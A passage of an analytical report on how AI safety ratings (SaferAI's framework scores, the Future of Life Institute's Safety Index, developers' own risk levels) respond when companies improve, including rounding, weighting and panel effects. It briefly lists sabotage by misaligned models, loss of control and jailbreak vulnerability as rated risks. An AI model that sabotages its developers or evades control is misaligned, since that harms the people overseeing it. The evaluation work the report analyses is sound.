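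In practice, the rule has not raised any developer's total. The published scores cover two kinds of safeguard at twelve developers, and outside verification does not exceed the internal average in any of these 24 cases. Anthropic and OpenAI each get 25% for outside verification of their security, but their internal averages are 40%, so both would have the same total if they dropped the provision. G42, Microsoft and Cohere are in the same position with 10% each. Amazon has no outside verification. Its score on that criterion would have to rise from 0 to 75% before its total changed, and the total would then rise by 0.04 points.

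This observed flat region is hard to defend. An outside auditor needs measures to audit, and the audit is probably most valuable when a company relies heavily on those measures. A weighted average of all three criteria would give some credit for every improvement, although it would also lower the score of a company that shows its defences only to auditors.

### Adding a risk to the list

A reversal is possible one step earlier, because a company that names more risks has more to define. Under the criteria, a framework should define its risk tolerance and capability thresholds "for all" risks, and its safeguards "for all" thresholds.

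Suppose a developer tracks three kinds of risk and has 50% on each of the criteria below. It then adds a fourth, harmful manipulation, and commits to testing for it, but hasn't yet worked out thresholds or safeguards. Its score for covering known risks rises from 25% to 50%. That criterion carries 5% of the total, so the gain is 1.25 points. The scorers now find gaps in four other places and lower each from 50% to 25%:

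| Criterion | Share of total | Change in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qualitative risk tolerance for all risks | 2.3% | −0.58 |
| Capability thresholds for all risks | 2.2% | −0.55 |
| Targets that misuse safeguards must meet | 0.9% | −0.21 |
| Misuse safeguards defined for all targets | 2.6% | −0.66 |

The losses add up to 2.0 points, so starting to test for another danger lowers the company's total by 0.75. Averaging over the available items has a similar fault.

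The example is invented, and nobody has reported a real case. But the criteria permit it, and the scorers do mark companies down for such gaps. G42 defined its misuse safeguards in detail for three capability levels but not for the fourth, and got 50%. xAI quantified the misuse harm it wants to prevent but set no tolerance for loss of control, and also got 50%. Only Google DeepMind set tiered thresholds for misaligned models, but it called them exploratory and gave no risk tolerance for them. Stelling and colleagues mention the missing tolerance when they explain the company's 10% score for risk tolerance, although its undefined terms were a problem anyway.

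One criterion measures whether a company justifies leaving out risks. According to the scoring guide, a company can also meet this criterion by covering every listed risk and breaking loss of control into parts, which makes sense because it then has no exclusions to justify. Stelling and colleagues describe Google DeepMind as the only developer to cover all four suggested risk domains, and they credit it with breaking down loss of control. Yet they gave it 10% for exclusions. Perhaps they found its coverage incomplete, since they gave it 75% for coverage. Full marks for exclusions would have added 4.5 points and moved the company from fifth place to third.

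### What each criterion is worth

A criterion's marginal reward is the product of the weights from the top of the tree down to that criterion. The following products are this report's own calculations from the published weights.

| Criterion | Weights (%) | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covering the risks in the literature | 25 × 40 × 50 | 5.00% |
| Publishing risk models for every domain | 25 × 40 × 40 | 4.00% |
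| Pausing when safeguards fall short | 25 × 65 × 20 | 3.25% |
| Using external auditors | 25 × 20 × 50 | 2.50% |
| Measurable targets for misuse safeguards | 25 × 65 × 30 × 35 × 50 | 0.85% |
| Strong "tone from the top" | 25 × 10 × 33 | 0.83% |
| Not interfering with outside evaluators' findings | 25 × 50 × 10 × 15 | 0.19% |

Covering the known risks counts for about 27 times as much as promising to let outside evaluators write their reports independently (non-interference). A company that raises its coverage score from 75% to 90% gains 0.75 points overall, four times what it would gain from a complete non-interference commitment. All twelve developers score 0 on non-interference, and if one of them made the commitment, its published percentage would probably not change.

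Nobody has measured how much risk either provision removes, so it isn't known whether the 27 to 1 ratio between their weights matches their effect on risk. The weights are the researchers' own judgments of importance. There is a reasonable case for a high weight on coverage, because a company is unlikely to prepare for a danger that it hasn't identified. But the value of non-interference depends on the rest of the framework. Seven other criteria, such as outside red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), replication of tests and external audit, together carry 10.5% of the total, and all of them are worth less if the company can suppress what the outsiders find. A weighted average can't reflect that dependence, because the promise not to interfere earns 0.19% whether a company invites ten outside evaluators or none.

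Tone and targets are easier to compare. A strong tone from the top means language showing that the company is committed to managing its risks. A measurable target might be a limit of 1% on successful jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. The ratings give the two almost the same weight, although the language takes only a paragraph to write, while outsiders can check the target and it will sometimes block a release if the company takes it seriously. Several developers already have 50% for tone, and none has more than 10% for measurable misuse targets, which is roughly what one would expect if companies did the easiest things first.

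Noise in the scoring can also exceed weights this small. SaferAI's July 2025 scores, as printed by the Future of Life Institute (2025), gave OpenAI 30% for classifying known risks. The later assessment gave it 63%, using the same two criteria and the same weights. OpenAI hadn't changed its framework since April 2025, so either the checklists or the scorers' reading of the text had changed. Classifying known risks counts for 10% of the total, so the difference adds 3.3 points, more than 17 times the entire value of non-interference.

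The later assessment also has smaller internal discrepancies. It scores G42's commitment to internal audits at 10%, 25% and 50% in different places, and the totals in its appendix are as much as one point higher than those in the main results. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable evaluators might disagree, and they publish the quotations and reasoning behind every score for readers to check. Even so, with discrepancies of this size, Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind means very little.

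### Good practice that nobody publishes

Everything so far assumes that a company writes down what it does. Suppose company A keeps its models behind excellent security, tests them thoroughly and has a framework of two vague pages. Company B does less of everything but describes it well. A dominates B in practice, yet B gets the higher score. A's score stays the same if it adds another safeguard without mentioning it, while B's goes up if it adds a promise that it won't keep.

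Something similar happens to real companies. In 2022 research, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, which looks for dangers that nobody has listed in advance. The company scored 0 for identifying unknown risks, because its framework doesn't include the practice and an outsider can't tell whether it continued. In the other direction, xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card (a public report on a model's tests and limits). The score for the commitment doesn't depend on whether the company kept it.

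SaferAI also gives a firm "we will" more credit than "we may consider", whatever the company goes on to do. In February 2025, xAI committed in its framework to outside tests of its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give outside teams unredacted versions of its publications, and its scores fell. Google DeepMind had said that it would update its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough, through red-teaming and revised threat models. In the next version of its framework, it said only that it "may" make these updates if it judged them necessary, and its score for monitoring safeguards fell. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that either company might have gone on testing exactly as before.

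SaferAI has a case for judging only what is published. It argues that a framework should, among other things, let staff, regulators and the public examine a company's plans before the danger arrives, which they can't do if the company keeps those plans to itself. Its criteria cover practices that it believes developers should document in public. Detailed commitments may expose a company to lawsuits, but SaferAI regards that exposure as part of the accountability a framework is meant to provide. It defines a low score to mean that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management.

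A's low score is correct as a rating of its framework, which is poor, but backwards as a rating of how safely A behaves. Readers will often take it as a rating of behavior. The headline of Semafor's report on the July 2025 edition, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), refers to practices, although SaferAI had reviewed documents. SaferAI's scale makes this confusion more likely because it describes the highest score as one where "implementation is exemplary".

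Firm wording can also conflict with honesty. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally from its framework and explained why at length. SaferAI had assessed the previous version and given Anthropic 50% for its pause policy, which was worth 1.6 points of the total. The Future of Life Institute has urged the company to restore the commitment, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI's analysis of the new framework, argues that on balance it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company won't follow in practice. Outsiders can't tell whether the commitment made a unilateral pause more likely. If Anthropic would never have paused alone, the old text earned points for a safeguard that didn't exist, and removing it would lower the score without making anyone less safe. If the commitment did make a pause even slightly more likely, a lower score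 would be right.

### Comparing editions

The first edition of SaferAI's ratings, in 2024, covered every public document, including system cards and research papers, and graded companies out of 5. In *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI reported that no company was close to "strong" risk management, which required a grade above 4. The July 2025 edition covered only frameworks and used percentages.

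Stelling and colleagues made the change for the sake of rigour, although it reduced breadth. They reasoned that a framework is a standing commitment, while a system card or paper may record something a company did only once. Developers also differ greatly in how much they publish, which could favour the larger ones, and system cards vary in depth even within a single company.

Because the scoring rules changed between the two editions, their scores aren't directly comparable. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower in July 2025 than in October 2024, and OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind. These changes may partly reflect weaker commitments, but a company with a lot of published safety research could also have dropped because that research no longer counted. To separate the two effects, someone would have to score the 2024 frameworks under the 2025 rules.

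The narrower scope also explains why SaferAI disagrees with other raters. SaferAI puts Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework commits it more explicitly to working out how its models could cause harm, while Google DeepMind's relies more on wording that leaves room for discretion. AI Lab Watch, which also considered what the companies did outside their frameworks, had Google DeepMind far in front.

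### A stricter rule for silence

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on what they disclosed doing instead of what they promised. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies signed eight commitments on matters such as red-teaming, security and watermarking. The researchers broke these into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company gets 1 on an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, show that it did what the indicator describes, and 0 otherwise. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses don't count.

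The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3% (equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple lowest, at 13%. These figures suggest that every indicator counts equally. If so, each is worth 3.3 percentage points, and a commitment's share of the score depends on how many indicators the researchers could draw from its wording. Public reporting has seven indicators and would make up 23% of the score, while the security of model weights (the files that make up a trained model) has three and would make up 10%.

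Companies averaged 17% on the security of model weights, and eleven of the sixteen scored 0. Some of the eleven may have poor security, or good security that they prefer not to describe. A few largely don't develop models, so the commitment hardly applies to them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. They scored missing evidence as 0 anyway, because the commitments were public and high-profile, and because each company then controls its own score by deciding what to disclose.

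Unlike leaving out missing items, the rule never rewards a company for hiding a weak safeguard, because a missing item already gets the lowest possible score, 0. But like any threshold rule, it gives no credit for some improvements. A company that goes from no insider-threat programme to a rudimentary one may gain nothing, and one that turns an adequate programme into an excellent one certainly gains nothing. Wang and colleagues accept that binary scores lose information, but chose them because a precise question leaves less room for the scorer's opinion. SaferAI's method leaves too much room for it, as OpenAI's two scores for one document show.

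Neither rubric distinguishes a company with no safeguard from one that has a good safeguard but has not disclosed it. Wang and colleagues propose fixing this in the commitments themselves, for example by requiring each signatory to publish a report after six months on what it had done for every commitment.

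## Panels, averages and letter grades: the AI Safety Index

SaferAI publishes every weight and score, so an outsider can trace a rating back to single sentences in a company's framework. The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to weigh the evidence as they see fit. It keeps their individual grades confidential and publishes only averages, but an outsider can still learn a good deal from these about how its AI Safety Index responds when a company improves.

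### How the panel's grades become a score

For the Summer 2026 edition, the Institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it into six grading sheets, one per domain. They asked the companies 35 survey questions about matters that firms seldom make public, such as whistleblowing policies and the independence of outside testers.

Seven reviewers then read the sheets. Each grades only the domains that match their expertise, giving every company one letter grade per domain. A short scale on each sheet explains the main grades. In Existential Safety, a D means vague or incomplete plans for keeping very capable AI under control, and an F means no credible strategy. The Institute then averages the grades, first across reviewers and then across domains. The number after each domain in the table is how many indicators it has.

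| Company | Risk Assessment (6) | Current Harms (9) | Safety Frameworks (4) | Existential Safety (4) | Governance & Accountability (4) | Information Sharing (10) | Overall grade | Overall score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | C | 2.01 |
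| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | F | 0.33 |

Because the domains count equally but contain different numbers of indicators, some indicators probably matter more than others. If a reviewer weighted all the indicators in a domain equally, each one in Existential Safety would make up 4.2% of the overall score (1 ÷ 24) and each one in Information Sharing 1.7% (1 ÷ 60). Whistleblowing, with three of the four governance indicators, would make up 12.5%. A company would get 1.7% of the score for endorsing a statement, issued by the Institute, that calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is consensus that it can be built safely. Real reviewers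 may weight the indicators quite differently.

The two averages are strictly monotone in the letter grades. If the panel stays the same and one reviewer raises a company's grade by a step, its score goes up. Monotonicity can fail earlier, when a reviewer turns as many as ten indicators into one letter. No rule governs that step, so a reviewer could lower a company's grade after it added a safeguard.

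The Institute doesn't assess how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely disclose this information. A company could therefore greatly improve the security of its weights without changing its grade. The Institute looks instead at how companies assess cybersecurity risks from their models.

### Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai

Alibaba Cloud has the same letter grade as Z.ai in five domains and a better one in governance, D- against F. Yet it ranks below Z.ai, with a score of 0.87 against 0.88. No other pair of companies in the table is out of order this way. If the scores were calculated from the letters, this would be a dominance failure, which an average with positive weights can't produce.

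This is probably because the Future of Life Institute averages unrounded domain scores but prints only their letters. Testing this requires knowing which scores each letter covers. The Institute publishes the value of each letter but doesn't say how it rounds. However, all 72 pairs of a score and a letter published in its last three editions are consistent with giving a company the highest letter whose value its score reaches. For example, a B- is worth 2.7, and Google DeepMind's 2.68 for risk assessment in the Winter 2025 edition earned a C+. DeepSeek got a D+ for 1.67, just short of the 1.7 needed for a C-.

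Under this rule, Z.ai's six letter grades are consistent with an overall score anywhere from 0.57 to 1.07, and Alibaba Cloud's with one from 0.68 to 1.12. All nine companies' published scores fall within their respective ranges. The Institute can't have averaged the letters' own values, because that would have given Z.ai 0.57 and Alibaba Cloud 0.68, which don't match their published scores.

It's easy to construct domain scores that fit. Suppose Alibaba Cloud leads by 0.45 in governance, but Z.ai leads by 0.25 in risk assessment, 0.16 in existential safety and 0.10 in safety frameworks. Z.ai is then ahead by 0.06 in total, or 0.01 on average, and all the letters can stay the same. So the published letters violate dominance, but the underlying scores probably don't.

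Nobody outside the Institute can confirm this for Summer 2026, because that edition omits the domain scores. The Winter 2025 edition gave them to two decimals, and averaging them reproduces all eight companies' overall scores, allowing for rounding. In any case, a gap of 0.01 is almost no evidence of which company is safer. If five people grade a domain, one of them can close the gap by raising the lower-scoring company's grade one step (0.3 ÷ 5 ÷ 6 = 0.01).

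### Where the letters change

OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 to 2.28 between the last two editions, and its grade dropped from C+ to C because the cutoff for a C+ is 2.30. Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade stayed at C. The change in OpenAI's score is so small that the Institute printed both grades in the same report, a C in the table and a C+ in the text.

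Rounding down also makes the grades look harsher than rounding to the nearest letter would. Anthropic scored 2.64, 2.67 and 2.66 in the last three editions, each closer to a B- than to the C+ it received.

The effect is strongest at the bottom of the scale. The highest score to get an F so far is 0.65 and the lowest to get a D- is 0.85, which fits a cut-off at 0.7, the value of a D-. An F therefore covers a range of 0.7 points, about twice as wide as any other letter below an A+. A company that got an A from every reviewer in one domain and an F in the other five would average 0.67 and get an F overall.

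One of the Institute's headline findings is that three companies failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe. But if the Institute had rounded scores to the nearest letter grade, xAI and DeepSeek would have received a D- and only Mistral would have failed. Under the rounding it used, xAI received the same F as Mistral despite scoring about twice as high.

The gap between F and D- also affects the scores, since the reviewers grade on the same scale. Moving from F to D- adds 0.7 to a reviewer's grade, while every later step adds 0.3 or 0.4. A company's first modest effort can therefore raise its grade about twice as much as a more demanding improvement later on. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai both have a D- for frameworks even though neither has published one, because reviewers gave them some credit for dedicated safety teams and for signing commitments. xAI has written and updated a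 framework, and it has a D, one step higher.

If a company improves but stays within the F range, readers can't tell whether its score moved. Reviewers noted approvingly that Meta had begun to engage with the most severe risks, but its grade for existential safety is still an F, as it was in Winter 2025, when it scored 0.33.

### When every reviewer raises a grade and the average falls

The average over reviewers is monotone only if the same people grade each edition. Suppose four reviewers grade a company's risk assessment in one edition, and the most lenient of them doesn't grade that domain in the next. The average can then fall even if the company's risk assessment has improved.

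| Reviewer | First edition | Next edition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | C (2.0) | C+ (2.3) |
| B | C (2.0) | C+ (2.3) |
| C | C- (1.7) | C (2.0) |
| D | A- (3.7) | does not grade |
| Average | 2.35, a C+ | 2.20, a C |

Every reviewer who graded the company twice raised its grade, but its domain grade fell. If reviewer D had stayed and also raised the grade one step, to an A, the average would have risen to 2.65. The 0.15 drop in the domain average lowers the overall score by 0.025, nearly the amount that lost OpenAI its C+.

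The Institute's published rules permit this. Reviewers cover only some domains, and the panel changes. Sharon Li and Yi Zeng joined for the second 2025 edition. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman graded in both 2025 editions but not in Summer 2026, when Robert Trager joined. Only David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell have served on all three panels. Since the Institute doesn't publish individual grades or say who graded which domain, outsiders can't check whether a reviewer's departure has ever lowered an improving company's average.

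The decimals from Winter 2025 do offer a clue about who graded what. Every letter is worth a multiple of 0.1, so the average of five grades must be a multiple of 0.02. In governance, all eight companies' scores are. In Information Sharing seven are, and the exception is Meta's 0.85, which is a possible average of four grades. The simplest explanation is that five people graded the domain and one of them skipped Meta. (Eight grades for every company would also fit, but only with an uncommon way of rounding ties.)

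If that's right, reviewers can affect the ranking within a single edition by not grading a company. Meta finished behind Z.ai, 1.10 to 1.12. A C- from the missing reviewer would have raised Meta's domain score from 0.85 to 1.02 and its overall score to 1.13, ahead of Z.ai.

A panel's overall strictness is less of a problem for the ranking. Axios points out that the Institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panelists share its concerns. But a strict reviewer who grades every company lowers all their scores and mostly preserves their order. Comparisons over time are less reliable, because a company's score can fall when the panel gets stricter. The Institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their own judgment and keeping grades consistent across reviewers and domains.

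### Comparing three editions

| | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indicators | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
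| Alibaba Cloud | | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | | | 0.33 |

DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in less than five months and then fell by more than half. The company's practices are unlikely to have changed that much in both directions.

In Summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute warned that it was scoring companies on norms, such as self-governance and information sharing, that are less prominent in China. For the Winter edition, it gave reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules in each domain. The reviewers commended the mandatory labelling of AI-generated content and the duty to report incidents, and DeepSeek's Information Sharing grade rose from an F to a C- (1.74). Part of the reporting duty dates from measures adopted in 2023, so DeepSeek was getting credit for a requirement that had applied to it all along. The better information was a good reason to change the grade, but the increase isn't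 evidence that DeepSeek became safer.

DeepSeek's conduct and the Index's measures also changed at the same time. The Institute reported that DeepSeek's employees had become more outspoken about severe risks and that the company had contributed to standards for them. The Institute also added three indicators on voluntary commitments and dropped two robustness tests that it couldn't repeat on new models. One of the dropped tests, by Cisco, measured how easily automated attacks could jailbreak a model. In its Summer report, the Institute had told DeepSeek to fix an "extreme jailbreak vulnerability". A newly added set of benchmarks also covers jailbreaks, but DeepSeek's scores before and after the change come from different tests.

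The fall to 0.47 is harder to explain by new evidence. Governance is the clearest example. In both editions, the Institute found that DeepSeek had no public whistleblowing policy, and in Summer 2026 it also found no reported incidents. Nothing in its account suggests that DeepSeek's governance got worse, yet the score dropped from 1.14 to below 0.7. Z.ai's governance score fell from 1.08 to an F with similarly little evidence. Most likely, either the reviewers or their way of treating missing information changed.

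DeepSeek's Current Harms score fell by at least 0.67, and the possible causes are hard to separate. The Institute assessed a different model, V3.2 instead of R1. It also added two indicators, one on how companies respond to serious incidents and one on military use, and the new evidence included American allegations that DeepSeek supports the Chinese military. If reviewers weight indicators equally, adding one on which a company does badly lowers its domain score even when its conduct hasn't changed. The average over available items, discussed earlier, falls for the same reason.

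The new indicators explain only part of the 0.52-point fall in xAI's overall score. Reviewers cited reports that people had used its model Grok to make child sexual abuse material on a large scale. But xAI's Current Harms score was already 0.57, so even a drop to zero would have lowered its overall score by only 0.10. Information Sharing accounts for at least 0.15 of the fall, since xAI went from 2.20 to a D there. xAI also didn't answer the survey, for the first time since the Index began, which may have contributed.

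Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from 2.65 (a C+) to a B-, even though reviewers for the same edition criticized the company for weakening its promise to pause development unilaterally. One reviewer thought this had damaged frameworks across the industry. The reviewers also found Anthropic's framework the most detailed and credited its provisions for outside review. Perhaps they judged that the additions outweighed the loss. But a rise of only 0.05 would have changed the letter, and a change of panel could easily produce that.

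### Whether openness invites criticism

A company that describes its safeguards gives reviewers something to criticize. The whistleblowing indicators are useful for checking whether this lowers its score, because the Institute scores the written policy separately from the company's record.

A company can't raise its score for the quality of the policy by withholding information. The Institute rates 29 features from 0 to 10, such as anonymous reporting and protection for staff who report breaches of a safety framework, and gives a 0 wherever it finds no information. Anthropic averages 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, while DeepSeek and Z.ai get 0.0. Google scores slightly higher than OpenAI even though OpenAI has published its policy and Google has only described its own in the survey.

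The track record works differently because it depends on disputes that became public. Reviewers complained that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud had records inconsistent with their policies, a complaint nobody can make about a company with no policy. They also objected that Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted no reported cases of retaliation. The Institute cautions that a lack of reported cases doesn't demonstrate accountability.

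Publishing a policy can end up lowering a company's score if a reviewer gives most of the weight to the company's record. Suppose a company scores 0 for transparency, 0 for policy quality and a neutral 5 for a blank record. It then publishes a policy that raises transparency to 7 and policy quality to 5, but an employee uses the policy, the case ends in a public dispute, and the record score drops to 0. With equal weights, the company's average rises from 1.7 to 4.0. With 80% of the weight on the record and 10% on each of the others, it falls from 4.0 to 1.2. The Institute's rules allow both weightings.

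The four companies that disclosed the most about their whistleblowing policies have the four highest governance grades, and the companies with blank records all have an F, so the grades give no sign that withholding information helps a company overall. Disclosure can still draw specific criticism. OpenAI was the only company to explain how its outside tests relate to internal use of its models, and it said the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The Institute now recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use beforehand. Other companies may do the same thing or worse without having disclosed it.

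Similarly, the Institute says reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, which has published limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and not for xAI, which has committed to military work "without ideological constraints". They praised Anthropic's limits and criticized its military involvement, including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Without the reviewers' individual grades, we can't tell whether the limits raised Anthropic's grade more than the scrutiny lowered it.

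### Mistral's objection

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the Index penalizes open-source efforts like its own. Mistral releases its models' weights so that customers can fine-tune them and add the controls that suit their use. It argues that open models also allow independent scrutiny and act as a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe.

One indicator seems to count against open weights, but it can't explain Mistral's position. It measures whether a developer stops others from removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning, which is very hard to do once anyone can download the model. With indicators weighted equally within each domain, it makes up 1.9% of the overall score, so going from an F to an A+ on it would add 0.08 and bring Mistral to 0.41, still an F and behind DeepSeek. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek also release open models, and all scored higher. Most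 of what the Institute asks of Mistral, such as a safety framework and a governance structure, is compatible with open weights.

The indicator for support of external safety research also favours openness. The grading sheet credits Mistral, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud with giving researchers "de facto deep access" through their open weights. For DeepSeek, it lists the open models and the company's release of partly trained versions, which help outside researchers. In Winter 2025, however, two reviewers questioned whether releasing the weights of frontier models might do more harm than good. A reviewer who thinks it does could mark a company down for the same release that the sheet lists in its favour.

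## Risk levels that AI developers assign to their own models

Unlike the Future of Life Institute's grades, the risk levels that developers assign to their own models have direct consequences for a company, because a higher level calls for stronger safeguards and sometimes a pause. At OpenAI and Google DeepMind, adding a safeguard usually doesn't change the level, as it didn't with Astra's Critical rating.

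### The rules at three developers

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Framework | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 |
| What the company assesses | Capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | Risk that remains after safeguards, for four kinds of threat | Capability in areas such as weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research |
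| Result | High, Critical or neither | A phrase such as "low", and whether models have crossed a capability threshold | Whether a model has reached a Critical Capability Level |
| What follows | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | A public case that the benefits justify the risk, with planned safeguards for each threshold | Tighter security, and a safety case before release |
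| Who decides | Company leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance bodies |

(Google DeepMind revised its framework in April 2026, so its column describes the version before that.)

OpenAI bases its risk levels on severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model could make existing routes to such harm easier, and a Critical one could open new routes. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a Critical model in cybersecurity as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards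 are sufficient, The Decoder reported, but it only makes recommendations.

Anthropic used to have a similar rule. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* let it deploy a model whose capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, or one that had passed a threshold if stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, were in place. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), keeps capability thresholds but attaches them to recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report estimating the risk that remains after its safeguards. The four threats it covers are help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, sabotage by misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend), and automated research that dramatically speeds up AI progress.

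### OpenAI's levels before and after mitigation

OpenAI once graded safeguards as well. Its first framework, from December 2023, gave each model a level from Low to Critical in four categories, before and after mitigation (OpenAI's word for adding safeguards). The highest of the four levels became the model's overall level. For example, the January 2025 system card for o3-mini rated it Medium overall before mitigation, with Medium in three categories and Low in cybersecurity. OpenAI could release a model only if its level after mitigation was Medium or lower, and could keep developing it only if that level was High or lower.

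Readers can compare the two levels to see what the safeguards contributed. A model that went from High to Medium needed its safeguards to qualify for release, while one rated Medium both times would have qualified without them. The overall level could still stay the same when protection improved, since better protection against cyberattacks wouldn't lower a level that was based on persuasion risk.

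In April 2025, OpenAI stopped assigning its models a risk level after mitigation. Fortune (2025) described the change as a loosening, because the company had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk and would now consider releasing High models with safeguards. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI instead promised stronger requirements for sufficiently minimizing risks. The change is smaller than Fortune's account suggests, because a dangerous model with excellent safeguards could be released under either version, as a Medium under the old one and as a High under the new one. The new label shows more plainly how dangerous the model itself is, but it no longer carries any information about the safeguards, which are now covered by a separate yes-or-no judgment.

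### Risk levels as a formula

Let c be a model's capability and s the strength of its safeguards, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). Leaving out the details, the current OpenAI rule is:

- The level is High if c ≥ h and Critical if c ≥ k, where k > h.
- The company may release the model if s ≥ r, where r depends on the level.

The level does not depend on s. Permission to release changes at one value of s, so an improvement that does not cross that value has no effect on permission. As capability grows, the level stays constant between thresholds and jumps at h and k.

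To see how this affects risk, suppose the remaining risk is c × (1 − s), the thresholds are 60 and 90, and the company does exactly what each level requires. The figures are invented.

| Capability | Level | Safeguards required | Remaining risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 59 | None | 0 | 59.0 |
| 60 | High | 0.80 | 12.0 |
| 89 | High | 0.80 | 17.8 |
| 90 | Critical | 0.98 | 1.8 |

The level never falls as capability increases, but the risk remaining after safeguards drops sharply at each threshold. The most dangerous model in the table has no level, so the levels do not rank the models correctly by danger. Real developers protect all their models to some extent, which makes the drop smaller, but any rule that requires much stronger safeguards at a threshold can produce this pattern.

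Stein-Perlman (2025) recounts in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that, until spring 2025, AI companies defended their models by saying that the models lacked dangerous capabilities. Then, within about three months, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their best models might help extremists make biological weapons, and that safeguards would prevent it. Stein-Perlman argues that the companies had never shown that the previous generation of models lacked these capabilities. If that's right, some earlier models, released without any such warning, may have posed more risk than the successors that carried one.

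Anthropic's current ratings avoid part of this problem because they are meant to describe c and s together. A partial safeguard can lower the rating even if it doesn't meet any standard. But the policy doesn't define how much risk counts as "low", so an outsider can't tell where the flat regions begin and end.

### Sen's objection to the poverty line

Economists had the same difficulty measuring poverty. They usually used the headcount, the share of people whose income is below a poverty line. In *Poverty: An Ordinal Approach to Measurement* (1976), Amartya Sen objected that the headcount fails two reasonable requirements: measured poverty should rise when a poor person loses income, and when someone takes income from a poor person and gives it to a richer one.

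Suppose the poverty line is $100 a week and five people earn $20, $60, $95, $150 and $200. Three of the five are poor, so the headcount is 60%. Giving $30 to the poorest person leaves it at 60%. Taking $10 from the poorest person and giving it to the one who earns $95 lowers it to 40%, even though the poorest person now has only $10. A government that wants a better figure quickly will help the people closest to the line.

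A required standard for safeguards works the same way. For the model in the table with a capability of 60, raising safeguards from 0 to 0.79 cuts the remaining risk from 60 to 12.6, but the model still can't be released. Raising them to 0.80 removes only another 0.6 and permits release. If a company has several models waiting for release, its engineers have a reason to work first on whichever is closest to 0.80, and no reason under the rule to take any of them past it.

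The comparison with poverty is limited because people below the poverty line stay poor however they are counted, whereas a model that falls short of the standard is supposed to stay unreleased. The public is then safe from it, and the missing credit for partial progress does less harm. Some safeguards also work only when they are complete, so partial progress on those deserves little credit. Sen's objection applies more strongly to models that a company already uses internally while it works towards the release standard. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that, before it expanded its monitoring, it had not monitored all of its training runs and other model use that involved tools.

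### Testing harder and looking worse

A developer can also get a worse risk level by testing its model more thoroughly. Suppose two developers train identical models with a capability of 65, and the High threshold is 60. The first runs quick tests that bring out 80% of the model's capability, measures 52 and releases the model without safeguards. The second runs thorough tests that bring out 95%, measures 62 and adds the required safeguards. The remaining risk is 65 for the first developer and 13 for the second, but only the second developer's model is labelled High.

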